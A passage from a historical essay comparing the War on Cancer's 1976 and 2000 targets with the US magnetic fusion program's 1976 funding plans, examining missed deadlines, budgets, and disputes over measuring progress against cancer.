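The date appears in the 1969 advertisement, where Quinn wrote, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" In March 1970 Yarborough told the Senate that his panel would recommend what was needed to find cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. That same month, at Quinn's request, Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution that made the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Both houses adopted it unanimously that summer.

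Nixon's January request gave no target year. On May 11, 1971, in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, he passed on a warning from experts that medical research is "notoriously unpredictable". He asked Americans to put on "the armor of patience" for a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". At the signing he said only that he hoped people would look back on the Act as the most significant action of his administration. But he had also called his proposal a "cancer cure program" and compared the effort to the Moon landing, which had met a famous deadline, and this probably helps explain why people came to remember a promise.

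In the advertisement, 1976 was only a slogan. Congress made it a target, at least on paper, but did not work out any scientific steps for reaching it. The panel proposed conquering cancer "at the earliest possible time", without setting a date. The nearest thing to a conditional plan was testimony Yarborough remembered from years earlier, in which researchers assured him that $1 billion a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. The institute's budget was still well below that in the mid-1970s, so nobody tested the claim as he remembered it.

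Vincent DeVita, who directed the institute in the 1980s, wrote in 1991 that the 1976 target had appealed to lay advocates but was too optimistic, "and everyone knew that". If they did, hardly anyone said so at the time. Rettig found no one in Congress, the institute, the American Cancer Society or the panel who publicly called the Rooney resolution preposterous, and he notes that the wider scientific community was silent too. All of them stood to gain from the money without being accountable for the date. By the summer of 1975 NBC was reporting that there was "little tangible to show" for the effort.

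### The Special Virus Cancer Program

Meanwhile, the search for human cancer viruses had become the institute's largest program of directed research. It began in 1964 as a $10 million program on leukemia. After researchers found viruses in solid tumors in animals, the institute started a second program. In 1968 it merged the two into the Special Virus Cancer Program. Spending reached $31 million in fiscal 1971 and $42 million in fiscal 1972.

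Baker and two colleagues, the industrial sociologist Louis Carrese and the virologist Frank Rauscher, had drawn up the original plan in three weeks. They adapted a method that engineers used to schedule the production of complex systems. Their chart showed the program's objectives, the possible ways of reaching them and the projects each one required. An engineer would also have written down a time for each step, but Baker's group could not give firm times because nobody knew how long the discoveries would take.

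The program paid for most of its work through contracts, in which an agency decides what it wants and pays someone to produce it. With a grant, by contrast, a scientist proposes a project and other scientists judge its quality. Endicott, who became the institute's director in 1960, thought contracts suited work that had to fit together. In 1962 he abolished the panels of outside scientists that had reviewed contracts for the drug-testing program, and left the decisions to his staff. He ran the virus program in a similar way.

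Contracts were a sensible way to buy supplies. Virus researchers in the 1950s had often worked with cell cultures that were mislabeled or contaminated with other viruses, so they could not be sure where a virus they found had come from. The program paid for large stocks of standard viruses, cells, antibodies and animals. Buying discoveries by contract was harder to justify, because a contract works best when the buyer can describe the product.

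In 1973, after growing criticism from scientists, the institute's advisory board asked a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* describes the committee's findings of March 1974. Most contract reviewers held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own work. The virus program had spent its $42 million in fiscal 1972 on 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each, while the institute's other virus research received $7 million through 100 grants, or $70,000 each. Good scientists sometimes could not get the materials they needed because they were outside the program.

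Zinder's committee thought that as the program's funding grew, its targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 and it seemed to have become "an end in itself". The committee blamed the poor quality of some of the research partly on the almost automatic renewal of contracts. It recommended ending all the contracts over three years, opening the money to competition and filling more than half the places on the review groups with outsiders. The advisory board adopted the recommendations as its policy, according to the Cancer History Project.

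However, Zinder's committee called the scientific case for studying viruses "well founded" and did not ask for a smaller budget. It said that most scientists thought viruses probably caused some human cancers. Researchers have since shown that viruses do cause nearly all cervical cancers and many liver cancers. But they have found no virus behind most human cancers, including the great majority of lung, breast, colon and prostate tumors. The program did not produce the general cancer vaccine its supporters had hoped for.

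The planners can fairly be criticized for quadrupling spending on one idea in eight years and for using a closed system in which few of the people they consulted had any reason to say that the idea was failing. They should not be blamed for testing an idea that turned out to be mostly wrong, since research programs have to do that. Contracts were also slow. Rauscher, who directed the institute from 1972 to 1976, complained that funding a new lead took 12 to 14 months through a contract and nine months through a grant, The Cancer Letter reported.

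### What the virus researchers found instead

By January 1976 John Moloney, who ran the virus program, was defending it on the grounds that it included some of the best basic research anywhere, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter. Basic research was far short of a vaccine, but his defense had some merit.

Some animal viruses cause tumors because they carry a gene that makes cells multiply. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that healthy birds have a close relative of the gene in Rous's chicken virus. The virus had picked up its version from a chicken cell. Healthy cells use such genes to control their growth, and a mutation can turn one into an oncogene, a gene that drives cancer. This helped explain how cancers could arise without a virus. Researchers looking for viruses that cause cancer had found some of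 the genes that go wrong in cancers generally, and drug companies later designed treatments based on them.

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had sat on the institute's advisory board, told DeVita in 1982 that it was unfair to regard the virus program as a failure, because most viral oncogenes probably had human counterparts. Baker quotes this in his history, along with similar praise from AIDS researchers. HIV is a retrovirus, like the mouse leukemia viruses. Retroviruses store their genes as RNA and copy them into DNA inside the cells they infect. When AIDS appeared in the early 1980s, virologists already knew how to grow retroviruses and detect the enzyme that does the copying.

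David Korn, who chaired the advisory board from 1984 to 1990, used this history to argue against targeting basic research at particular diseases, because no AIDS program had paid for the work that identified HIV. But a program targeted at cancer had paid for much of the virology, and Congress had funded that program in the hope of a vaccine. A directed program can therefore produce valuable knowledge while missing its target, though no one can know how much the same money would have produced through ordinary grants.

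### Newton's laws, and the reply

Many scientists objected to the Moon comparison at the time. Sol Spiegelman, a Columbia University biologist who studied tumor viruses, said an all-out effort against cancer would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Rocket engineers can use those laws to calculate the fuel and the route before launch. In 1971 cancer researchers did not know which changes turn a healthy cell into a cancerous one, so they could not list or schedule the steps to a cure.

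The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who served on Yarborough's panel, took a similar view. He supported the Act but recalled warning that scientists did not know enough for a direct attack and should make "no glib promises". In 1971 he wrote that biology had so far produced few answers about human cancer but had made it possible to ask sensible questions. Arthur Upton, who directed the institute from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why it had not matched the atomic bomb project or Apollo. He would answer that those were engineering projects, and that the science behind them was advanced enough to plan them in detail.

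This argument predated the Act. In 1945 a committee of medical scientists advising the government wrote that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive" and that advances against cancer might come from unrelated fields. It also acknowledged that a coordinated attack on one disease could work, as it had for malaria.

Lasker had little patience with any of this. The leukemia specialist James Holland told Retro Report that when he recommended more basic science, she replied, "Don't tell me about basic science. What we need is medicine for the people." Her side had a serious case, since more than 300,000 Americans a year were dying of cancer and doctors had made their greatest advance, in childhood leukemia, by trying drugs on patients without knowing what caused the disease. Howard Skipper, who had spent years working on cancer drugs, thought both kinds of research were necessary but said the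 government was paying for a cure, "not to have a thousand scientific papers written on esoteric science". Endicott defended testing suspected carcinogens in the same spirit, saying "why wait".

The weakness in the advocates' case was that it generalized from leukemia to other cancers. Drugs travel through the blood and kill rapidly dividing cells, which suits them to leukemia. Lasker's campaigners assumed that more drugs of this kind would also work against solid tumors, although by 1970 the screening program had been looking for drugs against those tumors for 15 years with little success.

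### Was the money aimed at the wrong thing?

The War on Cancer missed its 1976 date because researchers did not yet understand the causes of cancer. Critics often blame the government for paying for applications before that knowledge existed, but no division of the budget could plausibly have produced a general cure by then. The discovery that normal cells carry relatives of viral cancer genes was made only in 1976, and even with a perfect understanding of oncogenes that year, researchers would still have had to design drugs and test them in years of trials.

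The claim that the money went to the wrong work is harder to support. In fiscal 1971, before the Act, all contracts together came to $78 million, about a third of the institute's $230 million regular budget. After the Act, Rhoads wrote, many people feared that officials would waste the new money on hit-or-miss drug trials, but most of it went into research on how cells grow, divide and become cancerous. Schmidt said the same, and DeVita claimed that in the 1980s the institute had about a quarter of the NIH budget and paid for half of the molecular biology research in the United States. These men were defending their own record. Lederberg had less reason to flatter the managers and had feared a narrow program, but he too concluded that the institute had supported research broadly.

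In the early years, the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged on NBC that basic research in other fields was paying for the cancer program, and members of the advisory board partly agreed, The Cancer Letter reported. Schmidt later pointed out that the NIH budget had grown from about $1 billion in 1970 to more than $8 billion in 1991. But that growth is weak evidence of how other fields fared in the first few years, when the complaint was most pressing.

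The clearest harm from haste came in screening. In 1972 the institute and the American Cancer Society began offering breast examinations and X-rays to women at about two dozen centers, eventually enrolling more than 270,000. Rauscher presented the project as a success in January 1975. The oncologist Otis Brawley explains in The Cancer Letter's commentary on that report that nobody had yet fully assessed the value of mammography, and that the doctors reading the X-rays and biopsies had not had enough training. Two years later a pathologist re-examined 506 very small growths the project had found and decided that 66 were not cancer, even in its earliest form. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the armpit lymph nodes.

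## Fusion, 1970 to 1998: a plan with prices for speed, and budgets that fell short

After physicists at Princeton confirmed the Soviet tokamak results, American officials began predicting dates again. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that researchers would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 its officials said they were slightly ahead of schedule and expected breakeven (a gain, or Q, of 1) in the late 1970s. Both forecasts appear in *Fusion* (1979), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

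This time the forecasters got money. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) lists appropriations of $30 million for fiscal 1971 and $312 million for fiscal 1977, more than a sixfold increase after inflation. The increase was due partly to the tokamak's success and partly to the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which made Congress anxious about long-term energy supplies.

### Five paths to a power plant

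The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over fusion research, issued its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in July 1976. The plan set out what a power plant would cost and how soon it could run. The planners could not decide how badly the country needed fusion or how much it would pay, so they drew up five alternative programs, called Logics. The table gives costs in 1978 dollars, from fiscal 1978 until the demonstration plant starts.

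| Path | How the program would run | Plant starts | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research at whatever level the government chooses | Perhaps never | No estimate | No estimate |
| Logic II | New projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
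| Logic IV | Researchers work on a great many problems at once | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request gets money immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

In the plan's detailed tables, construction, equipment and operating costs add up to the totals, as do the yearly budgets for Logics II, III and IV. The yearly budget for Logic IV ends in 1993, which is also the start date GAO gives for it.

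Logic III was the planners' reference case. In 1981, Princeton would finish the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), the first American machine designed to burn deuterium and tritium. Its successor would either ignite a plasma or serve as a prototype reactor. Engineers would start building it in 1979 and finish in 1985. They would then spend six years building an experimental reactor that made net electricity, and another seven building the demonstration plant. These last two machines were serial steps, meaning work that cannot begin until an earlier result is known, and the planners scheduled each to start in the year its predecessor began running.

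Moving from Logic II to Logic IV brings the plant forward by 12 years and lowers the total cost by $1.5 billion. Finishing a project sooner usually costs more, but here it saves money because the laboratories run for fewer years. Operating costs fall from $10.1 billion under Logic II to $8.3 billion under Logic IV, while the cost of building the tokamaks stays at $2.63 billion.

Saving the last three years or so, by moving from Logic IV to Logic V, costs another $5.4 billion, or $1.8 billion per year saved. Nearly all of the extra money goes into construction. Spending on machines to test alternatives to the tokamak rises from $2.0 billion to $4.9 billion, because the government would build more of them at once instead of waiting to see which designs worked. The planners thought a faster program could be riskier, since builders would commit to each machine on less evidence, but that a larger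 budget could reduce risk by paying for overlapping attempts. They said they could not work out the net effect.

Logic IV's saving over Logic II also depends on treating a dollar spent in 2000 as equal to a dollar spent in 1980. A government that borrows pays interest on money it spends early. If each year's spending is discounted at an illustrative 5% a year after inflation, the faster plans cost more, with Logic II at about $8.2 billion, Logic III at $9.5 billion and Logic IV at $10.1 billion. The increases are modest until Logic V.

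Congress and the White House cared more about the yearly cost than the total. Logic III required the budget to exceed $750 million in fiscal 1982 and to peak above $1 billion in the mid-1990s, before inflation.

### The money that came

Fusion officials told GAO that the program had been following Logic III until recently, but would miss its milestones because they had not received the budgets they asked for. The shortfall was 7% in fiscal 1977 and 28% in fiscal 1978. The administration seems to have been responsible for most of it, since Rowberg's figures show that Congress gave fusion more than the president requested every year from fiscal 1977 to 1979.

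Managers protected physics research and cut reactor engineering by 22% in the first year and 33% in the second. GAO thought this was sensible, because power plant engineering would be of little use if TFTR failed to reach breakeven. But it also meant that engineers would be less prepared if the physics succeeded.

In 1979 a House committee asked the Department of Energy, which had inherited the program, how much it would cost to have a demonstration plant running by 1995 or by 2000. The department estimated $12.1 billion for 1995 and $11.9 billion for 2000, in 1981 dollars. The totals were nearly the same, but annual spending would pass $1 billion for the 1995 plant and peak at $700 million for the 2000 plant. Rowberg thinks the high annual spending was probably the main reason officials did not choose the faster schedule.

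The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on October 7, 1980, set target dates of 1990 for a fusion engineering device and 2000 for the demonstration plant. It also called for the fusion budget to double, after inflation, within seven years. But the Act only authorized this spending. Congress had to appropriate the money separately each year, and it never appropriated enough to meet the targets.

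By then the energy crisis was ending. Oil prices fell from their peaks of the late 1970s, and President Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, wanted private companies to pay for most energy research. His first budget cut the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million. But the administration treated fusion as long-term basic research and asked for an increase, from $396 million to $460 million. The fusion request fell by almost a fifth in fiscal 1986. Fusion's appropriation fell by 37% after inflation between 1984 and 1988.

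The next table compares what Congress appropriated with what two of the 1976 paths required. Figures are in millions of 1978 dollars, using Rowberg's inflation adjustment.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1980 | 329 | 528 | 297 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |
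| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 |

In 1978 the program's funding was still slightly above the level required by Logic II, the path to a plant in 2005. From 1980 it was below that level. Logic III would have produced a working plant in fiscal 1998, but between fiscal 1978 and fiscal 1998 Congress appropriated about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, 29% of what Logic III called for.

### A mirror machine that never ran

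The program's main backup to the tokamak was the magnetic mirror, a tube of plasma with a stronger magnetic field at each end, which reflects particles back toward the middle. A mirror can in principle run continuously, whereas the tokamaks of the time worked in pulses. It also tends to keep its plasma clean, because stray particles leave through the ends before they reach the wall. But the plasma leaks out of the ends too. In 1979 GAO put the expected gain of a simple mirror reactor at slightly more than 1, far too low for a good power plant. Researchers at Livermore hoped to plug the leaks with a tandem mirror, a long central tube with small mirrors at each end.

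The government built the Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) at Livermore to test this idea on a large scale. Construction finished in 1986, and the Department of Energy shut the machine down before anyone ran an experiment on it. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986) called the shutdown "a difficult, though necessary decision" after three years of budget cuts. The department saved the cost of running the machine, but it had already paid to build it and would not learn whether a tandem mirror could work at that size.

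Two groups of reviewers had warned against narrowing the program in June 1978, when the department was already spending about 65% of its magnetic fusion money on tokamaks. An advisory group that the department had set up thought it was too risky to favor one concept so early, or to put off the engineering problems until the physics was finished. A White House working group on basic research accused both the magnetic and the laser programs of moving "too rapidly" without properly assessing the results they already had, and thought competition between the two had encouraged them to skip steps. GAO agreed that work on more concepts would reduce the uncertainty, but with limited money it preferred to back the designs closest to breakeven.

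Each view had good arguments behind it. A program that spreads a small budget over many designs may never build a machine large enough to test any of them, and the tokamak had by far the best results. But the first design to reach breakeven may not make the best power plant. Experts from the electricity industry told GAO that the tokamak was the most complex of the leading approaches to scale up, which would tend to make it uneconomical.

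Dean writes that as budgets fell in the 1980s, managers kept the tokamak program going by taking money from the other magnetic designs. In the early 1990s many scientists rebelled against this, which led to a modest revival of other concepts, including the stellarator that Princeton had abandoned for tokamaks, and slowed tokamak work further. In 1995 Congress ordered the department to give alternatives more attention while cutting the total budget, so the revival had very little money to start with.

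### TFTR, JET and the end of the target dates

TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982. Europe's larger machine, the Joint European Torus (JET) at Culham in England, followed in 1983, and Japan's JT-60 in 1985. Physicists ran them for years on ordinary hydrogen or deuterium, partly because tritium makes a machine radioactive and hard to repair.

The large tokamaks produced impressive results when they used deuterium and tritium in the 1990s. In 1994 TFTR produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.27. In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts. Rowberg puts the best gain of the large tokamaks at about 0.6 and reports that the fusion power from tokamaks had risen nearly a trillionfold in 30 years.

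Dean describes these machines as having reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, but neither TFTR nor JET achieved a gain of 1, and a power plant would have to sustain a gain of about 20. Both were designed to hold their highest power for only a few seconds. Most of the heat came from outside the plasma, so physicists still could not observe a plasma that mainly heated itself.

The obvious next step was a machine whose plasma would ignite. The 1986 panel urged the government to build one, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, and argued that finishing it early would show whether burning plasmas behaved in unexpected ways. Congress refused to fund construction in 1988, citing the budget, and the department canceled the project in the early 1990s. In 1990, another committee proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a budget that would rise from $318 million to $620 million by fiscal 1996. The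 department adopted the date but did not get the proposed budget increase.

In fiscal 1996 the program received $244 million, about a third less than the year before. A new Congress wanted to reduce federal spending, and few people thought energy was urgent. Legislators told the department to concentrate on plasma science, and the department dropped its target date for a power plant. The cut ended plans for the Tokamak Physics Experiment, which was to follow TFTR. Princeton shut down TFTR in 1997.

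That left ITER, the reactor experiment that the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan had begun to plan together after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. By 1998 the partners had a detailed design but had postponed the decision to build it. Members of Congress doubted that the other partners would meet their commitments and that the tokamak was the most promising technology. Congress ordered the department to leave the project, and the United States withdrew that year. It had no plan to build a large fusion reactor of its own.

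### Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on a lack of money, and the 1976 plan is their best evidence. The simplest version of their argument is that planners told the government what a power plant would cost, the government paid less than a third of that, and so no plant was built. Dean illustrates this with a chart showing Logic III's budgets far above the actual ones. Rowberg, who wrote for Congress's research service, partly agrees. He writes that with full funding, researchers might have proved scientific feasibility and "possibly" had a demonstration plant running on schedule.

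The budget figures partly support the argument. Nobody could have expected 29% of the money to produce a plant in 1998, and the United States built none of the three large tokamaks that were supposed to follow TFTR. It is much harder to show that Logic III would have worked if Congress had fully funded it.

The planners' dates depended on experimental results as well as money. They wrote that engineers would build the large machines of the 1980s "assuming good results are obtained on earlier facilities." For Logic III, they estimated that with the same funding path, the demonstration plant would start in 1995 if results were better than expected and in 2005 if they were worse. If a 1979 review rated the physics as poor, they would reassess the tokamak in 1982, and they gave no completion date for that case. Quoting 1998 as the date that enough funding would have achieved leaves out this dependence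 on results.

The first milestone, scientific feasibility, is the clearest test because its date hardly depended on which path the government chose. GAO lists it as 1981 under Logics II, III, IV and V. The government did pay for TFTR, the machine meant to demonstrate feasibility, but TFTR never reached breakeven. Officials blamed tight budgets for moving its completion date from June 1980 to March 1982. But the July 1976 plan already gave the date as mid-1981, so about a year of that delay was in the schedule before fiscal 1977 began.

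In the early 1980s physicists also found that the harder they heated a tokamak plasma with beams, the faster it lost its heat, which the planners had not allowed for. In 1982 a German group found a way of running the machines that roughly doubled the confinement time, but designers still had to revise their estimates of how large a reactor must be. Under Logic III, engineers would have started TFTR's successor in 1979, before these results, and would probably have made it too small. The reference budget covered only one tokamak at each stage, and a second attempt would have taken more money and several more years.

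The people who wrote the plan also had an interest in larger budgets. Dean chaired the planning committee, and more than 30 researchers at laboratories, universities and companies with fusion contracts contributed suggestions. That interest is a reason to check their figures against other estimates, though it doesn't make the figures wrong, and they warned readers not to follow the plan blindly. The estimates varied widely. The department's 1979 figure for a plant in 2000 comes to about $9 billion in 1978 dollars. Logic III would have required about $14 billion from 1981 onward for a plant in 1998. Also in 1979, officials told GAO that showing fusion was commercially practical would cost about $18 billion, though that figure may have included other work. Because these estimates differ so much, they can't show that any particular sum would have been enough.

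Dates slipped even while budgets were growing. Funding rose about sixfold after inflation between 1970 and 1979, while the forecast for breakeven moved from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s. In 1974, as funding was starting to rise quickly, the forecast for a demonstration plant moved from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. Large machines take years to build, so the money of the late 1970s could not have produced results by 1980. That excuses some of the delay, but the forecasters knew how long construction took.

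Laser fusion researchers worked on a separate budget, mostly for weapons research, and Dean writes that they fared "considerably better" after 1980 and built many new machines. In 1975 officials had told Congress to expect laser fusion to break even in fiscal 1978, but it didn't do so until December 2022. Although lasers face different problems from tokamaks, this record makes it harder to believe that steady funding would have kept magnetic fusion on schedule.

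By 1998, Europe and Japan had not built a fusion power plant either, or even started to build an ignition machine. Their tokamaks performed at least as well as TFTR, and the 1986 panel found that both had kept their funding and plans stable and that each by then matched or exceeded the American effort. Supporters of the underfunding argument can answer that no country ever spent at the rate of Logic III. GAO reported that European governments planned to spend about $633 million through their joint program in the five years to 1980, while Logic III called for $2.8 billion in the five years to 1982.

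Worldwide spending on fusion by 1998 may have come close to the full price of Logic III. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration estimated in 1976 that Americans did about a third of the world's fusion research, measured in working years. If that share had held, and a year's work cost about the same everywhere, the world would have spent roughly $13.6 billion in 1978 dollars by 1998. This estimate is very rough, and much of the money paid for similar machines in different countries, so it bought less than a single program might have. The estimate still suggests that coordination was part of the problem. Each program could afford a machine like TFTR, but none wanted to pay for the next one alone, and the joint project spent more than a decade on negotiations and design.

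Delays also caused some of the cuts. In 1984 the House Appropriations Committee expressed concern when the department said that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks this was a turning point, after which Congress pushed the program toward science and its funding declined. Budget deficits and falling oil prices also contributed to the cuts. But a graph of falling budgets and slipping dates cannot show which caused the other, because legislators were reacting to the dates.

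Full funding would probably have produced an ignition experiment by the early 1990s, with the mirror tested and reactor engineering much further along. A working demonstration plant by 1998 would still have been unlikely, because every large machine would have had to work the first time and engineers would have needed materials that could survive the neutrons. In 1979 GAO reported that a reactor's inner wall, if made with existing materials, would last ten years or less. Engineers had yet to build the intense source of fusion neutrons they needed to test a better wall under realistic conditions.

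## Cancer, 1984 to 1997: the goal for 2000 and the dispute over measuring progress

In the mid-1980s the National Cancer Institute (NCI) set a new goal of halving the US cancer death rate by 2000. Anyone could check this goal against death certificates, whereas supporters of the 1976 target had never said what would count as conquering cancer.

### How the institute planned to halve the death rate

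In July 1985 the institute's advisory board approved a staff report on the goal. The excerpts in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* define the goal as a death rate 50% below the one then projected for 2000. A year later Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, described the goal in *The Next Fifteen Years* as half the 1980 rate. The two versions were close, since the rate had been rising by about 0.4% a year and at that pace half the projected rate for 2000 would have been about 46% below the 1980 level.

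DeVita estimated that halving the share of Americans who smoked by 1990 would lower the cancer death rate in 2000 by 15%. He estimated further reductions of 3% from fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer, 10% to 15% from giving every patient the best existing treatment, and 10% from new treatments already in sight. These reductions total 38% to 43%. He gave no figure for changes in diet, which would have had to supply most of the rest of the goal.

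The staff report assumed that better treatment would raise five-year relative survival by 1.5% a year, compounded, from 49% to about 61% over 15 years. Survival had grown at that pace since the early 1960s, when it was about 38%. But in the latest figures, it rose only from 48% for patients diagnosed in 1973–75 to just over 49% for those diagnosed in 1976–81, about a third of the assumed pace.

The smoking estimate depended on people quitting early. After a smoker quits, the risk of lung cancer may take ten years to fall by half, so quitting in 1999 would do little to lower the death rate in 2000. In 1987, 31% of men and 28% of women still smoked, according to The Cancer Letter's *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It's Too Early* (1990), and the share was falling by only about one percentage point a year. The target for mammograms was 80% of women in the recommended age groups,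 but only 14% to 19% were getting them.

Diets had hardly changed. Women got 36.4% of their calories from fat in 1986, compared with 36.5% in the early 1970s. The target was 30%. It was also unclear how much a change would have helped. The staff report used an estimate that diet accounted for 35% of cancer deaths, but the plausible range was 10% to 70%, and researchers were still testing whether changing people's diets would prevent cancer.

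The plan also called for an annual budget of about $2 billion by 1990, with twice as many cancer centers and twice as many patients in clinical trials. Congress never came close to providing the money. The goal depended on these conditions, which were not met, so its failure is little evidence of what the full program would have achieved. However, even with a full budget, a research agency could not have brought about the changes in smoking and diet. David Korn, the board's chairman, recognized this in 1985 and warned that much of the effort would be "out of our hands" and that the institute might end up "chasing elusive goals", but the board approved the report unanimously.

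### Bailar and Smith's count

In May 1986 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Progress Against Cancer?*, which forecast that the country would miss the goal. John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa examined whether the country had made any overall progress against cancer since 1950. They used federal death records up to 1982 and adjusted the rates to the age structure of the 1980 population. They also looked at new cases and survival, but had those figures only for white patients in about a tenth of the country. Rates in the table are per 100,000 people.

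| Measure | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Crude death rate | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Age-adjusted death rate | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +9% |
| Age-adjusted rate of new cases | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8% |
| Five-year relative survival | 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5% |

Someone could quote the first row to show disaster or the last to show success. Bailar and Smith chose the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. This measure removes the effects of population growth and aging, and changes in diagnosis affect it less than they affect the other measures. Combining all cancers also prevents people from picking the ones that suit their argument. The institute had chosen the same measure for its goal for 2000 but still judged its past work by survival.

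Bailar and Smith wrote that by this measure "we are losing the war against cancer". They called 35 years of work focused on treatment "a qualified failure" and recommended moving research toward prevention. They thought it unrealistic to expect the death rate to stop rising and then fall by half in 14 years.

### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Earlier diagnosis alone can raise survival rates a great deal. Suppose 100 people develop the same cancer and all die of it. Without screening, doctors diagnose them at 65, when symptoms appear. With screening, doctors find the same tumors at 63, but treatment makes no difference.

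| Patients | Age at death | Years lived after diagnosis at 65 | Years lived after diagnosis at 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 67 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 72 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 75 | 10 | 12 |

Five-year survival rises from 40% to 60% because the 20 people who die at 69 now count as survivors. Everyone dies at the same age as before, so the death rate doesn't change. Statisticians call this lead-time bias.

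Bailar and Smith worried more about growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have caused harm. If screening also finds 25 of these, 85 of 125 patients (68%) survive five years. New cases have risen by a quarter, and there are still 100 deaths.

Real data showed the same pattern. In randomized trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier and recorded much better survival, but about as many people died as in the comparison group. In 1974, many more women had mammograms after the wives of the president and vice president were diagnosed with breast cancer. Reported cases jumped for a year, with no matching change in deaths.

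GAO examined the problem at the request of a House subcommittee. Its staff interviewed specialists at two cancer centers for each of 12 common types of cancer. *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987) concluded that patients really were living longer with all but one of the 12, though the gains were often smaller than the published rates suggested. Survival improved most for leukemias and lymphomas, and more slowly for carcinomas, the tumors of organ linings that make up about 85% of cases.

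GAO also pointed to changes in how precisely doctors staged cancers. A better scan may show that a patient's tumor has spread when it was thought to be confined to one organ. Moving that patient from the early-stage group to the late-stage group can raise average survival in both, because the patient is sicker than most early-stage patients but healthier than most late-stage ones.

Institute officials dismissed a draft as "opinion, not fact", according to The Cancer Letter's *GAO Draft Report Lukewarm On Cancer Survival Improvement* (1987). The health department also found the draft too negative but agreed to describe the biases in future editions of its cancer statistics.

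### What the total left out

DeVita and Korn replied to Bailar and Smith in the journal that October. They argued that a single number could not sum up a program that included basic research, and that deaths in 1982 often reflected treatment given between 1972 and 1975. Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement by 1981 should have appeared in the 1983 figures, but none had.

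That answer covered only part of the delay, since doctors also take years to adopt a treatment. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist who favored aggressive chemotherapy, wrote that giving drugs after breast cancer surgery began in the mid-1970s but became widespread only in the 1980s. This defense, however, undermined the goal for 2000, which assumed that doctors would adopt new treatments quickly.

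Others objected that lung cancer dominated the total. Without it, the death rate had fallen by 13% since 1950 instead of rising by 8%. Bailar and Smith saw no reason to leave out only the cancer with the worst trend. Deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had fallen for reasons that had little to do with treatment. When those two were excluded along with lung cancer, the rate barely changed, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. This is their best evidence that treatment had done little to lower the overall death rate.

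The strongest criticism was about age. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas showed that between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate had fallen in every age group under 50 and risen in the older ones. It fell by 31% among people aged 30 to 34, from 25.1 to 17.3 deaths per 100,000, and rose by 21% among people aged 65 to 69, from 597.6 to 722.7. They suspected that part of the rise among old people came from doctors identifying cancers they would once have recorded as senility. Bailar and Smith replied that a fall of 8 deaths per 100,000 matters much less than a rise of 125.

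That is true for counting deaths, but death rates by age group can also show where the total is heading. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, agreed that deaths were the right measure. But his paper *Progress Against Cancer* (Doll, 1989) called Bailar and Smith's assessment "profoundly wrong" because they had pooled all ages. Cancer in a 75-year-old may result from decades of smoking, while cancer in a 35-year-old can only reflect fairly recent causes and treatments. Among white Americans under 20, the death rate had fallen by 46% in 30 years, almost entirely because of better treatment.

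Doll concluded that "we are clearly winning the war". His figures were better evidence of progress against cancer than of better treatment. Among men aged 20 to 44 in England and Wales, lung cancer deaths had fallen by 55%, mainly because the men smoked less and their cigarettes contained less tar. Stomach cancer deaths had fallen by more than two-thirds, for reasons nobody fully understood.

### The death rate turns

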